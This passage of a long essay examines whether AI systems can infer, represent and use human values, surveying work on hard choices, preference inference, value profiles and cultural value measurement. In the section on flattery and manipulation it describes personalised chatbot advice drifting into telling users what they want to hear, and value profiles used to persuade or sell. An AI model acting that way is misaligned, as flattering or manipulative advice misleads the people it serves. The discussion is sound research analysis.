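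Another suggestion is to give each option a range of scores. Law might get 60–80 and music 55–85, and because the ranges overlap, neither option ranks above the other. Chang's *Parity, interval value, and choice* offers a mathematical proof that such intervals can't represent parity. One difficulty is that if the higher salary moves law to 61–81, the new range overlaps with the old one, so a program that ranks options only when their ranges don't overlap would no longer count the raise as an improvement.

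Wang's proposal works better. It lets a program use several sets of weights, each a reasonable way to trade one value against another, and rank two options only when every set puts them in the same order. In the earlier example, reply A to Ana supports going abroad and reply B supports a course near home. Suppose their scores are the same as before, and any weight on self-direction between 0.45 and 0.65 is reasonable for her. A slightly better version of A, which mentions a scholarship, scores 0.25 on security instead of 0.2.

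| Weight on self-direction | Answer A | Improved answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.515 | 0.543 | 0.630 |
| 0.65 | 0.655 | 0.673 | 0.510 |

The improved answer scores higher than the original at both ends of the range, but neither version scores higher than B at both ends. The program can therefore count the scholarship as a benefit and still classify the choice as hard. Ordinary multiplication and addition are enough. Wang presents the idea as a concept and hasn't tested it, and someone still has to set the range. If the lowest reasonable weight were 0.55 instead of 0.45, A would score higher across the whole range and the choice would no longer count as hard.

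An agent that recognises a hard choice still has to resolve it. Wang argues that people can deliberate until they come to prefer one option, whereas current AI agents could only pick arbitrarily. Chang holds that when people's existing reasons don't settle a choice, they can create new ones by committing to an option.

Commitment also protects people from losing money through a series of choices that each look permissible. Suppose a clarinettist swaps her career for a slightly worse legal one, swaps that for a slightly worse musical one, and then pays to get her original career back. She ends up where she began, with less money. Broome argues that choosing law over music is also a decision against any lesser career in music, so she should turn down the second swap unless she disowns her earlier choice. A program that makes decisions would similarly need to keep a record of what it had turned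 down. A program that only gives advice can avoid the problem more easily, by telling Ana that her choice is hard and leaving the commitment to her.

### What behaviour doesn't reveal

Hard choices also make it difficult for programs to learn people's preferences from what they do. Wang notes that someone who flies to Lisbon rather than Barcelona may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have found the choice hard and then formed a preference by deliberating. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves more generally that behaviour alone doesn't determine what a person wants, even if an observer knows what they would do in every situation.

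Their proof divides a person into two parts. The reward function, R, says how much she wants each action in each situation. The planner, p, turns those wants into behaviour and contains all her reasoning, including her mistakes and biases. The observer sees only the behaviour, π, where

p(R) = π

The objection to inferring values can then be put as follows:

1. A program that watches people sees their behaviour, but not their wants or their planners.
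2. Many different combinations of wants and planner produce exactly the same behaviour.
3. Neither more observation nor a preference for simple explanations singles out the right combination.

A program therefore can't work out what people want from their behaviour alone.

Suppose Ben always spends his Saturdays in the shop, although he could go fishing. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Reward for the shop | Reward for fishing | How Ben chooses |
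|---|---|---|---|
| He gets what he wants | +1 | −1 | Takes the highest reward |
| He gets what he least wants | −1 | +1 | Takes the lowest reward |
| He wants nothing in particular | 0 | 0 | Goes to the shop regardless |

The first two explanations make the same prediction about every other decision in Ben's life, because negating all his rewards reverses the ranking of his options, and replacing a perfect maximiser with a perfect minimiser reverses it back. In Armstrong and Mindermann's notation, −p is the planner that treats any reward as its negative, so −p(−R) = p(R). A program built to satisfy Ben's wants would keep him in the shop under the first explanation and out of it under the second.

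This is worse than the ambiguity about the simulated drivers in Shanghai. A different road network, where saving fuel takes more time, could have shown which value mattered more to those drivers, but no new setting would separate the maximiser from the minimiser.

Scientists often prefer the simplest of several rival explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it. Changing two signs takes only a short extra instruction, so the minimiser is almost as simple as the maximiser.

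Some absurd explanations are probably simpler than the truth. One is that Ben wants to do whatever he does and never makes a mistake. This explanation requires little more than a list of his actions, while a realistic one also has to specify his mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of a human planner would have to include many details like this.

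The measure of simplicity depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true explanation happens to be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore reasonably restrict their result to languages that can express operations such as negation briefly. They offer only informal arguments that the true explanation is complex, but the point about the minimiser doesn't depend on them and is enough to show that a program can't use simplicity to determine whether Ben loves the shop or hates it.

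Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of learning values. People constantly judge what others want and when others are acting against their own interests, and their judgments often agree. People must therefore share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone, and a program could use such assumptions too. The assumption that people usually try to get what they want is enough to rule out the minimiser.

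To distinguish wants from ordinary mistakes, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a further assumption, that people make sensible use of their limited time, memory and attention. On this assumption, an application that Ana spent months preparing is better evidence of her values than an evening in front of the television. They claim only that this may avoid the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered related ideas and thought them extremely difficult to put into practice.

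Even if we just ask Ben, his answers are also behaviour, and a perfect minimiser would choose the most misleading words available. A questionnaire therefore counts as evidence only if people mostly mean what they say. This assumption is so modest that a developer seems to have little reason to reject it.

Deciding whether Ben stays in the shop out of love or fear of change requires more contentious assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They also cite one in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known decision puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A developer who tells a program what counts as a mistake is therefore also judging how people ought to live.

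### The reasons behind a preference

Even a correct ranking may say too little. Suppose Ana and her friend Carla both prefer Lisbon to Toronto, Ana because she could visit her parents more often and Carla because she admires Lisbon's school of architecture. If the school closes, Carla has lost her reason to go but Ana hasn't. More generally:

1. A person's reasons determine what she would want when circumstances change.
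2. A ranking or a score doesn't contain her reasons.
3. So a program that has only the ranking or the score can't reliably tell what she would want in new circumstances.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a "thin" concept because it conveys only that one option is better than another. A "thick" concept such as beauty, health or honesty also describes what it evaluates. A program has to do more than look up a feature to apply a thick concept. To judge whether an action is helpful, for instance, it has to work out what the person being helped is trying to do.

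*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) adds that preferences mix values with impulses, social pressure and addiction. Someone who scrolls through social media for hours may value human connection or may be unable to stop, and her clicks look the same either way.

Edelman and colleagues think that naming a value helps, but that words alone also leave too much open. They imagine a student who asks a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam. A chatbot told to be helpful could supply the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas and let him work out the answers. Slogans are even more ambiguous, since "Family Values" can express a political allegiance as easily as care for one's family. Edelman and colleagues rely mostly on examples and don't measure how often models go wrong, and a capable model may well respond sensibly to the student. Their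 stronger complaint is that nobody can check whether it will interpret "helpful" the same way next time.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gives a deeper reason to think that scores leave something out. On her account, to call something good is roughly to say that it is rational to value it, and to value it is to take a favourable attitude towards it that can survive reflection. These attitudes differ in kind as well as in strength. In Chang's example of the worry, if one unit could measure the value of both a child and a beach holiday, a parent should see losing the child as the same sort of loss as losing the holiday, only much bigger.

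Anderson asks what someone should do if she can save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship. She argues that in ordinary moral thinking, people consider what they owe to a mother and what they owe to a friend, and don't add up the overall worth of each. Where comparing their overall worth would serve no practical purpose, she thinks there is no fact about which is worth more. Ana might think about her parents in the same way. She couldn't learn from a high benevolence score for answer B whether she had promised to help with the shop, or whether her parents had released her from the promise.

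Chang replies that people sometimes do have to compare such goods, and that two things can be comparable without having any valuable property in common. She is right that Ana has to give the university an answer. But Anderson can agree and still deny that Ana should decide by estimating how much her parents are worth.

Raz makes a related point about money. Someone offered a large sum to leave his spouse for a month will typically be indignant. In Raz's view, this is because refusing to treat companionship and money as exchangeable is part of what makes a person capable of companionship, not because companionship is worth more than the money.

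Chang thinks friendship and money can be ranked. People who would never sell a friendship might gladly give up money to gain one, which suggests that they put friendship above money, at least up to some threshold. A program could follow the rule that no sum below the threshold justifies giving up a friend. That would often produce the right behaviour, though Raz could object that a friend who checks the threshold is already thinking about friendship in the wrong way.

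### Thick models of value

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want programs to model how people form preferences, and propose three stages for doing this. In the first, separate procedures evaluate the options by different concepts, such as loyalty or adventure. The second stage, called commensuration, weighs these evaluations against each other where it can, based on the situation, and may leave some options unranked. It can also record the reason for a trade-off. The third stage chooses an action that fits the resulting order, even if that order is incomplete. If Ana's father were ill, for example, the second stage might give more weight to loyalty and record his illness as the reason.

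Edelman and colleagues call for "thick models of value", structured representations that limit what can count as a value without dictating which values people should hold. They compare this to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence but doesn't tell anyone what to say. They describe four ways to build such models, and one project might combine several of them:

- Restrict values to a certain kind of thing, such as standards that are part of living well and not just a means to something else. This would exclude getting rich.
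- Require a link to real life. A rule would count as a norm only if a community actually accepted it or it came from a legitimate process.
- Test whether a value or norm does the job that values and norms do, such as staying useful from many points of view or letting people with different interests live together.
- Ask whether a new value improves on an old one. When honesty and tact conflict, for instance, respect for the other person may explain when each should come first.

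Their main example is a method called moral graph elicitation, which several of the same researchers developed. A chatbot interviewed people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. The interviews were meant to get past slogans and find out what people focus on when they choose. Some participants at first wanted the model to say that the Bible forbids it. On reflection, they focused on whether the girl could talk to mentors she trusted and connect the choice to her own faith and conscience. Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation, and a program assembled these judgements into a graph.

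In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value hadn't won. This is some evidence that people would accept the method, but it doesn't show that the graph captures their values accurately or that a model trained on it would give better advice. A chatbot that asks people to reflect may also steer their reflections. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models in general as "still mostly theoretical".

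These proposals change what programs compute but still rely on computation, since a graph of values and a record of someone's reasons are both data. Osman and d'Inverno's taxonomy already goes a little way in this direction. It links fairness to what it means in a particular community, though not to why the community cares about it. Language models may help fill in such structures, since Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the models have learned roughly how people use many evaluative words.

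Thick models can't resolve the objection that valuing something means having a certain attitude toward it. A program can record that Ana loves her parents, and why, without loving them itself. That would matter if the program were to take her place as a daughter, but an adviser only needs to understand her reasons well enough to respect them.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result concerns only inference, one of the three senses in which values might be computable. A developer can get around it by letting Ben state his values and assuming that he means what he says. Incommensurability is mainly a problem for using values to choose. A single score can't represent it, but a program with a range of weights can represent a hard choice and still have no way to calculate the answer. Incommensurability also affects inference, because a person's choice doesn't reveal whether she found it hard. Thinness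 is a problem for representation when a program stores only rankings or labels, and for use when Ana's circumstances change in a way that nobody foresaw.

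## The case for modelling values person by person

The weights or reasons a program stores must come from someone. To answer Ana, it could use her own or those of a group she belongs to, such as her country, generation or religion. The case for using her own is partly philosophical, concerning who holds values and who has a claim to good advice. It is also technical, because it depends on whether a program can learn a person's values more accurately than it could guess them from the person's group.

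### Why persons come first

The philosophical case begins with what it takes to hold a value:

1. To hold a value is to care about something in a way that guides one's choices.
2. Only persons care about things in this way.
3. So "this country values tradition" is shorthand for facts about persons, such as what most citizens care about or which laws they have passed.

If this is right, a model of a country's values summarizes the values of many people, and a program advising one of them should use that person's own values instead when it can.

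The second premise conflicts with Schwartz's definition, under which a "social entity" can hold values. A monastery's rule may commit it to poverty even if most of its monks would like more comfort, and it seems natural to say that the monastery values poverty. People wrote the rule and people enforce it, but none of them need privately value poverty. The argument works better against demographic groups, such as women over 50 or people with a degree. These groups have no rules, meetings or leaders, so it's hard to see what, other than their members, could hold the values.

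A second argument is that group labels stereotype people. Suppose 80% of people in Ana's country put family duty above independence. A model that assumes this about everyone gives the other 20% ill-fitting advice whenever the two values conflict. Language models may also learn a distorted picture of the group. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, asked more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore what they themselves valued and, separately, what they thought their community valued. When the researchers had language models play members of these communities, the models' answers were closer to the perceived community values in nearly every culture. A model that imitates Ana's neighbours may therefore reflect what they think the community values rather than what they value themselves.

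In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) add an argument based on choice. People can to some extent choose their values, but not where they are born or what opportunities they grow up with. The researchers appeal to luck egalitarianism, roughly the view that people shouldn't be worse off because of circumstances they didn't choose, and suggest that it may be fairer to represent someone by values she endorses than by a group she never chose to join. They accept that upbringing also shapes values. But choice probably matters less than the fact that a person can reconsider and reject a value, which she can't do with her place of birth.

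The third argument is that Ana is the one who can complain if the advice ignores what she cares about, because she asked the question and will live with the result. Telling her that the advice suited the average citizen would not answer her complaint. The general view, which political philosophers call normative individualism, is that only the interests of individuals ultimately count, and groups matter because of what they do for their members.

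A defender of group modelling could accept nearly all of this. A doctor owes treatment to the individual patient but still consults statistics about people of the same age. Similarly, Ana's claim to be served as an individual doesn't imply that her own answers are the best evidence of what she values. A program that had only two of her answers might predict her values better from her nationality than from those answers.

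### What a person's answers reveal

*Aplaud* (2026) frames the technical question as whether a model that has someone's answers to some survey questions can predict her answers to others. An early large test appeared in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (2024, revised 2025). The paper introduced IndieValueCatalog, a dataset built from the answers of 93,279 people to 253 questions in the World Values Survey, with the possible answers rewritten as plain statements. A coarse version merges the answers into opposing sides, with a little over two statements per question. Even this version allows about 10^86 combinations, so nobody could predict all of a person's answers by luck.

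The researchers held out 800 people for testing and gave GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, varying amounts of information about each of them. They also tried simpler methods and trained models of their own.

| Basis for the prediction | Correct, two-sided statements |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with no information about the person | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o with demographics | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o with 50 of the person's statements | 60.6% |
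| GPT-4o with 200 of the person's statements | 63.5% |
| The most common answer worldwide | 65.0% |
| The answers of the most similar respondents | 73.7% |
| The best trained model | 74.7% |

GPT-4o did better when given more of a person's statements, but it needed 50 of them to do as well as it did with a short demographic description. Even with 200, it did worse than always picking the most popular answer, which requires no information about the person. On a finer version of the dataset, which keeps more of the original answer options, GPT-4o scored 40.7% with demographics and only 35.6% with 200 statements.

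They don't show that the opinions are uninformative, though. The method in the sixth row finds other respondents whose answers resemble the person's and copies what they said. It beats the most common answer by 8.7 percentage points, so the person's statements must contain useful information that GPT-4o failed to use. The method also shows that a model of an individual can learn from other people. It picks the people it uses to predict Ana's answers because they answer as she does, not because they share her nationality. The table lacks a row for the most common answer in each person's own country, which would be a fairer baseline for individual modelling than the most common answer in the world.

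The GPT-4o scores are also two years old, and newer models might use the statements better. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, using a panel of Dutch households whose members answer surveys year after year. They gave models 500 people's answers from before 2023 and asked them to predict each person's 2023 answers to the panel's regular questionnaires on topics such as health, politics and values. GPT-5.4 predicted 47.8% of the answers exactly with only the questions, 50.7% with 34 background facts such as age and income, and 52.1% with a written summary of the person's earlier answers added. Adding the earlier answers closest in meaning to the new questions raised this to 53.1%.

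Predictions that used the person's own history scored 2.4 points higher than those that used the background facts alone. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 gained similar amounts. An exact match is a demanding standard, since a prediction of "agree" counts as wrong if the person said "strongly agree". The earlier answers also came from one-off surveys that may not have covered the new topics. More worryingly, the models did worst with people whose answers were unusual, who are the people a group average serves worst and individual modelling was supposed to help most.

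### Describing a person in a few sentences

Sorensen and colleagues instead compress a person's answers into a short text. One language model, the encoder, reads some of the person's ratings, for example of whether chatbot replies are toxic, and writes a value profile that would explain them. One profile includes the phrases "High tolerance for offensive language" and "Narrow definition of toxicity". A second language model, the decoder, reads the profile and a new item, and estimates the probability of each rating the person could give. The researchers trained only the decoder, partly to keep the profiles in ordinary language, because two models trained together might have developed a code that people couldn't read.

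To find out how much a profile tells the decoder, they measured its usable information. When a person gives a rating, the decoder's loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability it had assigned to that rating. The loss is 0 if the decoder was certain and right, and grows as the rating becomes more of a surprise. Then

usable information = average loss without the profile − average loss with it

Suppose a decoder with no information about Ana gives her actual rating a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. With her profile, the probability rises to 0.7 and the loss falls to 0.36, so the profile supplies 0.33 units of usable information. If using all of her earlier ratings instead raises the probability to 0.8, they supply 0.47 units, so the profile keeps about 70% of their usable information. The researchers trained a separate decoder for each kind of information, including one for no information,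 so no kind had the advantage of a better-suited decoder. They tested each decoder on people who were not in its training data.

The experiments used six datasets, and the main conclusions come from the four large ones, which cover political opinions, hate speech, toxic chatbot replies and moral judgements. The best profiles, written by Gemini 1.5 Pro, kept more than 70% of the usable information in the ratings on all four. Demographics added little except on American political opinions, where knowing someone's party or ideology helps a lot. Profiles and demographics together generally predicted best, which suggests that each contains information the other lacks.

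ValuePrism, the dataset of moral judgements, is weaker evidence about people than it looks. Each of its "raters" is a single value, right or duty rather than a person, and its ratings are verdicts from that one point of view, so it is unsurprising that a short text about values can summarise it. The result for the other three datasets is still good. The models are from 2024, and newer encoders may well write better profiles, since larger ones already did so in this experiment.

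Sorensen and colleagues also asked how many different profiles a population needs. Their program drew up 100 candidate profiles, chose a handful that together best predicted people's ratings, and assigned each person the one that fitted them. On political opinions and toxic replies, eight shared profiles predicted about as well as individual ones. On hate speech and moral judgements, the shared profiles kept at least 20% of the usable information but fell short of individual profiles. The "raters" in the moral dataset are thousands of different values rather than people, so of these last two results, only the one on hate speech concerns people.

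The eight types are groups, but they don't undermine the case for modelling individuals, because they group people who judge alike and don't always follow demographic lines. For political opinions, one type consisted almost entirely of conservatives and another mostly of liberals, although the program had no data on anyone's ideology. For toxic replies, the types were spread fairly evenly across every demographic group, and two types alone predicted ratings better than people's countries did. A developer who sorted those raters by country would have missed most of their disagreements.

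Another advantage of a text profile over 200 survey answers is that a person can read it. Sorensen and colleagues checked that profiles change predictions in ways that make sense. In one example, about the morality of not getting vaccinated, the decoder put 92% on "moral" when given a profile that stresses individual liberty and 94% on "immoral" when given one that stresses the collective good. Given two profiles and two predictions, Gemini matched them correctly 80–96% of the time, depending on the dataset.

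### Fitting advice to a profile

Predicting Ana's ratings is easier to test than advising her well. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) test whether a model's advice can reflect a person's priorities. They started with 959 Americans who had filled in Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire and chose 152 of their profiles that differed from one another as much as possible. They also had a language model write 1,501 situations in which two values conflict, each ending in a request for advice. In a sample of real chatbot conversations, a quarter of the requests for personal advice contained such a conflict.

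For each question, their program rates how relevant each value is, as 0, 0.5 or 1, and multiplies this rating by the person's centred score. It puts the two values with the highest products into the prompt, along with an instruction to play down relevant values that the person ranks below her own average. The results below for Ana and Ben use the scores from the earlier questionnaire example and made-up relevance ratings for a question about studying abroad.

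| Value | Relevance | Ana's score | Ana's product | Ben's score | Ben's product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 1 | +1.0 | +1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Benevolence | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.25 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Tradition | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Power | 0 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 | 0.0 |

The model would build Ana's advice on self-direction and benevolence and play down tradition. Ben's advice would start from tradition and benevolence.

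Poole and Jahanbakhsh also tried two ways of changing the model itself. One adds a pattern for each chosen value to the model's internal activity while it writes. The other trains a small add-on for each value, using pairs of answers in which only one expresses the value strongly. A second language model then rated how strongly each of the model's answers expressed the relevant values, and the researchers correlated these ratings with the person's own ranking. A correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

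| What Llama-3.1-8B received | Match with the person's ranking | Quality of reasoning (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.13 | 4.0 |
| Demographics | 0.13 | 4.0 |
| The full value profile | 0.29 | 3.6 |
| The two selected values | 0.37 | 3.8 |
| The two selected values and the activity patterns | 0.48 | 3.2 |
| The two selected values and the trained add-ons | 0.52 | 3.4 |

Age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation made almost no difference. The model did better with less, well-chosen information about a person than with the full profile. The conditions ranked in the same order for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, although the researchers could test only the first four on it. Both models are small and older, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models could do.

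The match is also a fairly narrow measure. If a prompt names self-direction, the model will probably talk about it, and a rater looking for it will find it. Human readers noticed less of a difference. On a six-point scale, 51 people rated the two selected values only 0.19 points higher in the personalised answers than in the ordinary ones.

It is also unclear whether a questionnaire profile is the right target. Poole and Jahanbakhsh use these profiles because Schwartz's values are supposed to hold steady across situations. Yao and colleagues tested this by having participants fill in the 21-item questionnaire and later rank the values that mattered to them in concrete situations. For pairs of values, the order in the questionnaire matched the order in the situation about 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

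Part of this poor result must be noise, because the short questionnaire is not very reliable and a language model had to translate people's own words for their values into Schwartz's ten. But the rankings also changed with the subject. Averaged across the four cultures, people gave conformity more weight than self-direction in questions about law and rights, but in questions about their own lives they gave self-direction about three times the weight of conformity. An answer could therefore match Ana's questionnaire and still misjudge what matters to her about Toronto. Asking her about Toronto would fix this, and it would make her profile more detailed and even more individual.

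### Disagreement over what expresses a value

People differ in how much weight they give to each value, and they may also disagree about what counts as an expression of it. For *Whose Values?* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues collected 5,211 posts from the feeds of American X users and had 1,079 people rate how strongly the posts expressed each of Schwartz's 19 values. Each person rated 30 posts, after a short training and a test of whether they understood the values. One user posted that not every disability is visible. The raters all agreed that this post expressed concern for everyone's welfare and had nothing to do with tradition, but they disagreed about humility. Some read it as a reminder to be humble when judging other people, and others saw little humility in it.

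The correlation between two people's ratings of the same post averaged only 0.20. This measure understates agreement. Most posts express few values, so most ratings are 0, and a small difference in one rating can move a value past many others in the ranking. Epstein and colleagues therefore recommend using the figures only to compare methods.

| Compared with one person's ratings | Average correlation |
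|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.17 |
| One other person | 0.20 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o trained on posts that people agreed about | 0.29 |
| The same model adjusted to the person | 0.33 |

The adjustment uses 25 extra questions about how strongly a given post reflects a given value. The researchers chose these from a smaller study with 51 people, picking the pairs of post and value that best distinguished one kind of rater from another. A simple statistical model for each value then combined a person's 25 answers with the trained GPT-4o's ratings. The adjustment made the largest changes for humility, caring and dependability, the values people disagreed about most. The test used new posts but not new people, so the gain might be smaller for someone new to the system.

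People's own values explain some of the disagreement. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement and personal security, people who held the value more strongly were more likely to see it in a post. If this carries over to advice, two users who give achievement the same weight could disagree about whether an answer respects that weight.

This disagreement is a problem for Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' method, which assumes that people agree on what each value means. Without that agreement, a program has to learn what each person means by a value as well as how much weight she gives it. Poole and Jahanbakhsh acknowledge a similar gap in their system, which uses one shared model to identify which values a question raises for everybody. The disagreement strengthens the case for modelling individuals, because a group's average reading of "humility" will be wrong for many members, but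 it also gives a program more to learn about each of them.

### Thin data, privacy, flattery and harmful values

Most users will never answer 57 questions, and Yao and colleagues object that it is costly to collect enough data on each user. The feedback that companies already have may not help much. Yao and colleagues sorted the reasons people gave for preferring one chatbot answer to another in conversations about values or controversial subjects. Only 11.4% of the comments mentioned agreement with the person's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. A thumbs-up for a clear answer about studying abroad is weak evidence of what the user thinks about family duty.

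There are easier ways to learn a person's values. Epstein and colleagues got a measurable improvement from 25 questions, and Sorensen and colleagues' shared profiles let a program assign a new user to a type from a few ratings. A program could also infer values from a person's conversations. In *Value Faces* (2026), twelve language models each rated people's values in 245 conversations, which the researchers had sorted by the kind of relationship involved. The models largely agreed on how the values ranked in each kind of relationship, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. This agreement is better evidence of consistency than of accuracy, because models that learned from similar text can make the same mistakes. When there is little data on a person, a program can start from the values typical of her group and revise them as she says more. This is compatible with the philosophical case,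 provided that her own answers ultimately override the group's typical values.

Better data makes the privacy problem worse. A value profile can reveal someone's politics or religion even if she never mentioned either, as shown by the types that turned out to match conservatives and liberals. Sorensen and colleagues call profiles guesses that people may not want anyone to make, and would rather let users write or edit their own. They compare this to reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's idea of adjusting one's principles and judgements until they fit together. The program proposes principles based on what Ana has said and done, and she removes those she doesn't endorse. Poole and Jahanbakhsh say responsible use requires informed consent that the user can withdraw. Group modelling also raises privacy concerns, since it requires knowing which groups Ana belongs to, but her nationality reveals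 less than a page about what motivates her.

It would also be less useful to someone who wanted to manipulate her. Poole and Jahanbakhsh accept that advice shaped to a person's values is likely to be more persuasive, and that a company could use the same profile to sell her something. They don't think any change to the method can remove this risk, because personalisation makes advice more persuasive. They suggest telling users when a system has tailored an answer to their values, which would help only with companies willing to disclose it.

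Advice meant to serve a user's values can end up telling her what she wants to hear. The difference is clear in principle, since Ana's profile should affect how much weight the advice gives to independence but not the estimate of how the shop would cope without her. But Poole and Jahanbakhsh's system also tells the model to play down values that matter less to her. When they removed this instruction, the answers matched people's profiles less well. Their measure therefore rewards an answer for saying little about tradition, even though the case for staying may be just what Ana needs to hear. Human readers rated the reasoning in the most personalised answers only slightly lower than in ordinary ones, at 3.9 against 4.1 out of 5, but a well-reasoned answer can still be one-sided. A better system might present the case for each option, as in Overton pluralism, and then identify which one fits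 her priorities.

Some people's values are harmful to others. Schwartz's list includes power, and a man who values control over people most might ask how to keep his wife from taking a job. Poole and Jahanbakhsh found that answers were hardest to steer toward self-enhancement values such as power and achievement, and suspect that the models' tendency toward cautious, prosocial answers interferes. This resistance is welcome in the man's case, but it is unfair to a user who only wants to build a successful business and keeps getting advice about giving back to the community.

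Normative individualism gives at least part of the answer, because the wife is a person with claims of her own. A developer who personalises advice out of respect for persons has the same reason to withhold help that would wrong someone else. But a program can't work out where that limit lies from the man's profile, however accurate, because the profile contains only what he cares about.

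## The case for modelling values by group

A profile of one person's values, however accurate, leaves out the people around her. Ana's chatbot could have a perfect record of her values and still be unable to tell her whether her future neighbours in Toronto would find it rude to turn down an invitation. Some tasks are directly about groups. A health ministry planning a vaccination campaign needs to know how views vary across the country, and a scholarship committee that uses a model to sort applications wants it to apply the committee's priorities, whoever is using it.

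A statement like "this country values tradition" can mean four different things:

- Members share the value: most people in the country care about tradition.
- The value is a summary: tradition has a high average rating, even if people disagree widely about it.
- The value resides in institutions: schools, courts and public holidays uphold tradition, whatever people privately think.
- The group itself holds the value: it has committed itself to tradition as a body and acts on that commitment.

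Any one of these four claims can be true without the others. For example, a monastery's rule may require poverty while its monks would like more comfort, and a survey of the monks would miss the value in the rule. The claims also need different evidence. Surveys can test the first two, but evidence of values held in institutions also comes from laws and customs, and evidence of a group's commitments comes from what it has agreed to do.

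### Culture in minds and in institutions

The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, who compared surveys of IBM employees in dozens of countries, called culture the "collective programming of the mind" that distinguishes one group's members from another's. People who grow up in the same country have similar families, schools and workplaces, which leave them with similar values. On this view, culture is in people's heads, so averaging their survey answers is a fairly direct way to measure it. A country whose people disagree about most things is a problem for this view, because it would seem to have hardly any culture.

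Schwartz once held a similar view. In *Causes of Culture*, Schwartz (2009) described culture as the meanings, customs, norms and values that prevail among a society's people. In a 2014 article, he moved culture outside the individual. *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences* (Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke, 2020) quotes his new definition of culture as a "latent, hypothetical construct", which means that researchers can't observe it and have to infer it from its effects. On this view, culture is a system of standards that underlies a society's institutions, such as what its schools reward and what its courts punish. People meet these standards as expectations and pressures, but respond differently because their temperaments and experiences differ, so a strong culture is compatible with wide disagreement.

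Schwartz argues that even if culture isn't in people's heads, we can measure it by averaging their answers, because people can be treated like the items of a test. No single question in a maths test measures ability well, because the answer also depends on things like whether the pupil happened to revise that topic. Over many questions these accidents tend to cancel out, and the total reflects what the questions have in common. Similarly, Ana's rating of tradition mostly reflects Ana, but the average of a thousand people's ratings may reflect the pressures they all live under.

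A standard formula shows how well this can work. If r is the share of variation in a score that lies between countries, and a researcher surveys n people in each, then

reliability of a country's average = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If r is 0.1, one person's answer has a reliability of only 0.1 as a measure of the country, but the average of 100 people's answers has a reliability of 0.92, and the average of 1,000 has a reliability of 0.99. Averages can therefore distinguish countries precisely even if the people within each country differ greatly. But even a perfectly measured country average would leave 90% of the variation among people unexplained.

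Schwartz proposes that cultures differ in how they respond to three problems that every society faces.

| Problem | One response | The opposite response |
|---|---|---|
| How closely people are bound to their group | Embeddedness: people find meaning in the group's shared way of life | Autonomy: people find meaning in their own ideas (intellectual) and feelings (affective) |
| How to get people to act responsibly towards others | Egalitarianism: people treat one another as equals | Hierarchy: people accept unequal power and roles |
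| How to deal with nature and the social world | Harmony: fit in with the world as it is | Mastery: change the world to suit one's goals |

To measure embeddedness, he averaged each value's ratings within each of 195 samples from 70 countries and looked for values whose averages rose and fell together. Fifteen of these values, including obedience, politeness and social order, form the embeddedness score. Egypt and Yemen score especially high, and Switzerland and Austria score especially low.

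Some evidence suggests that the score measures more than private opinion. Across at least 72 countries, greater embeddedness correlates with larger households, more corruption in business, less democracy and less equality for women, and each correlation is stronger than .50. The differences between countries are also stable. In 21 countries that Schwartz compared over an average of seven years, the earlier and later scores correlated at .90, even though the period included the end of communist rule in Poland and Hungary. But these correlations can't establish that institutions shape people's values, because people with such values may also build and keep such institutions. Schwartz thinks that culture and a country's wealth or political system influence each other.

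One historical study he cites fits Hofstede's account at least as well as his own later one. It found that among ethnic groups in the United States, those whose ancestors came from European countries where serfdom had ended more recently placed less value on autonomy. These groups had been living under American institutions, so families and communities must have brought much of the difference from Europe. Probably both accounts are partly right. Steinert (2023), in *A Bridge Between Disciplines*, draws on anthropology to suggest that values exist "out in the world" as well as in people's heads, for instance in rituals and in people whom a society holds up as examples. A developer who accepts this would have reason to look beyond surveys, because a country's school rules, for example, may reveal standards that few respondents would think to mention.

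### An average or a distribution

Averages can also hide how divided a culture is. Suppose half the people in one town rate tradition 6 and stimulation 2, and the other half do the reverse, while everyone in the next town rates both values 4. The two towns have identical averages, but closing the old market would probably cause conflict only in the first town.

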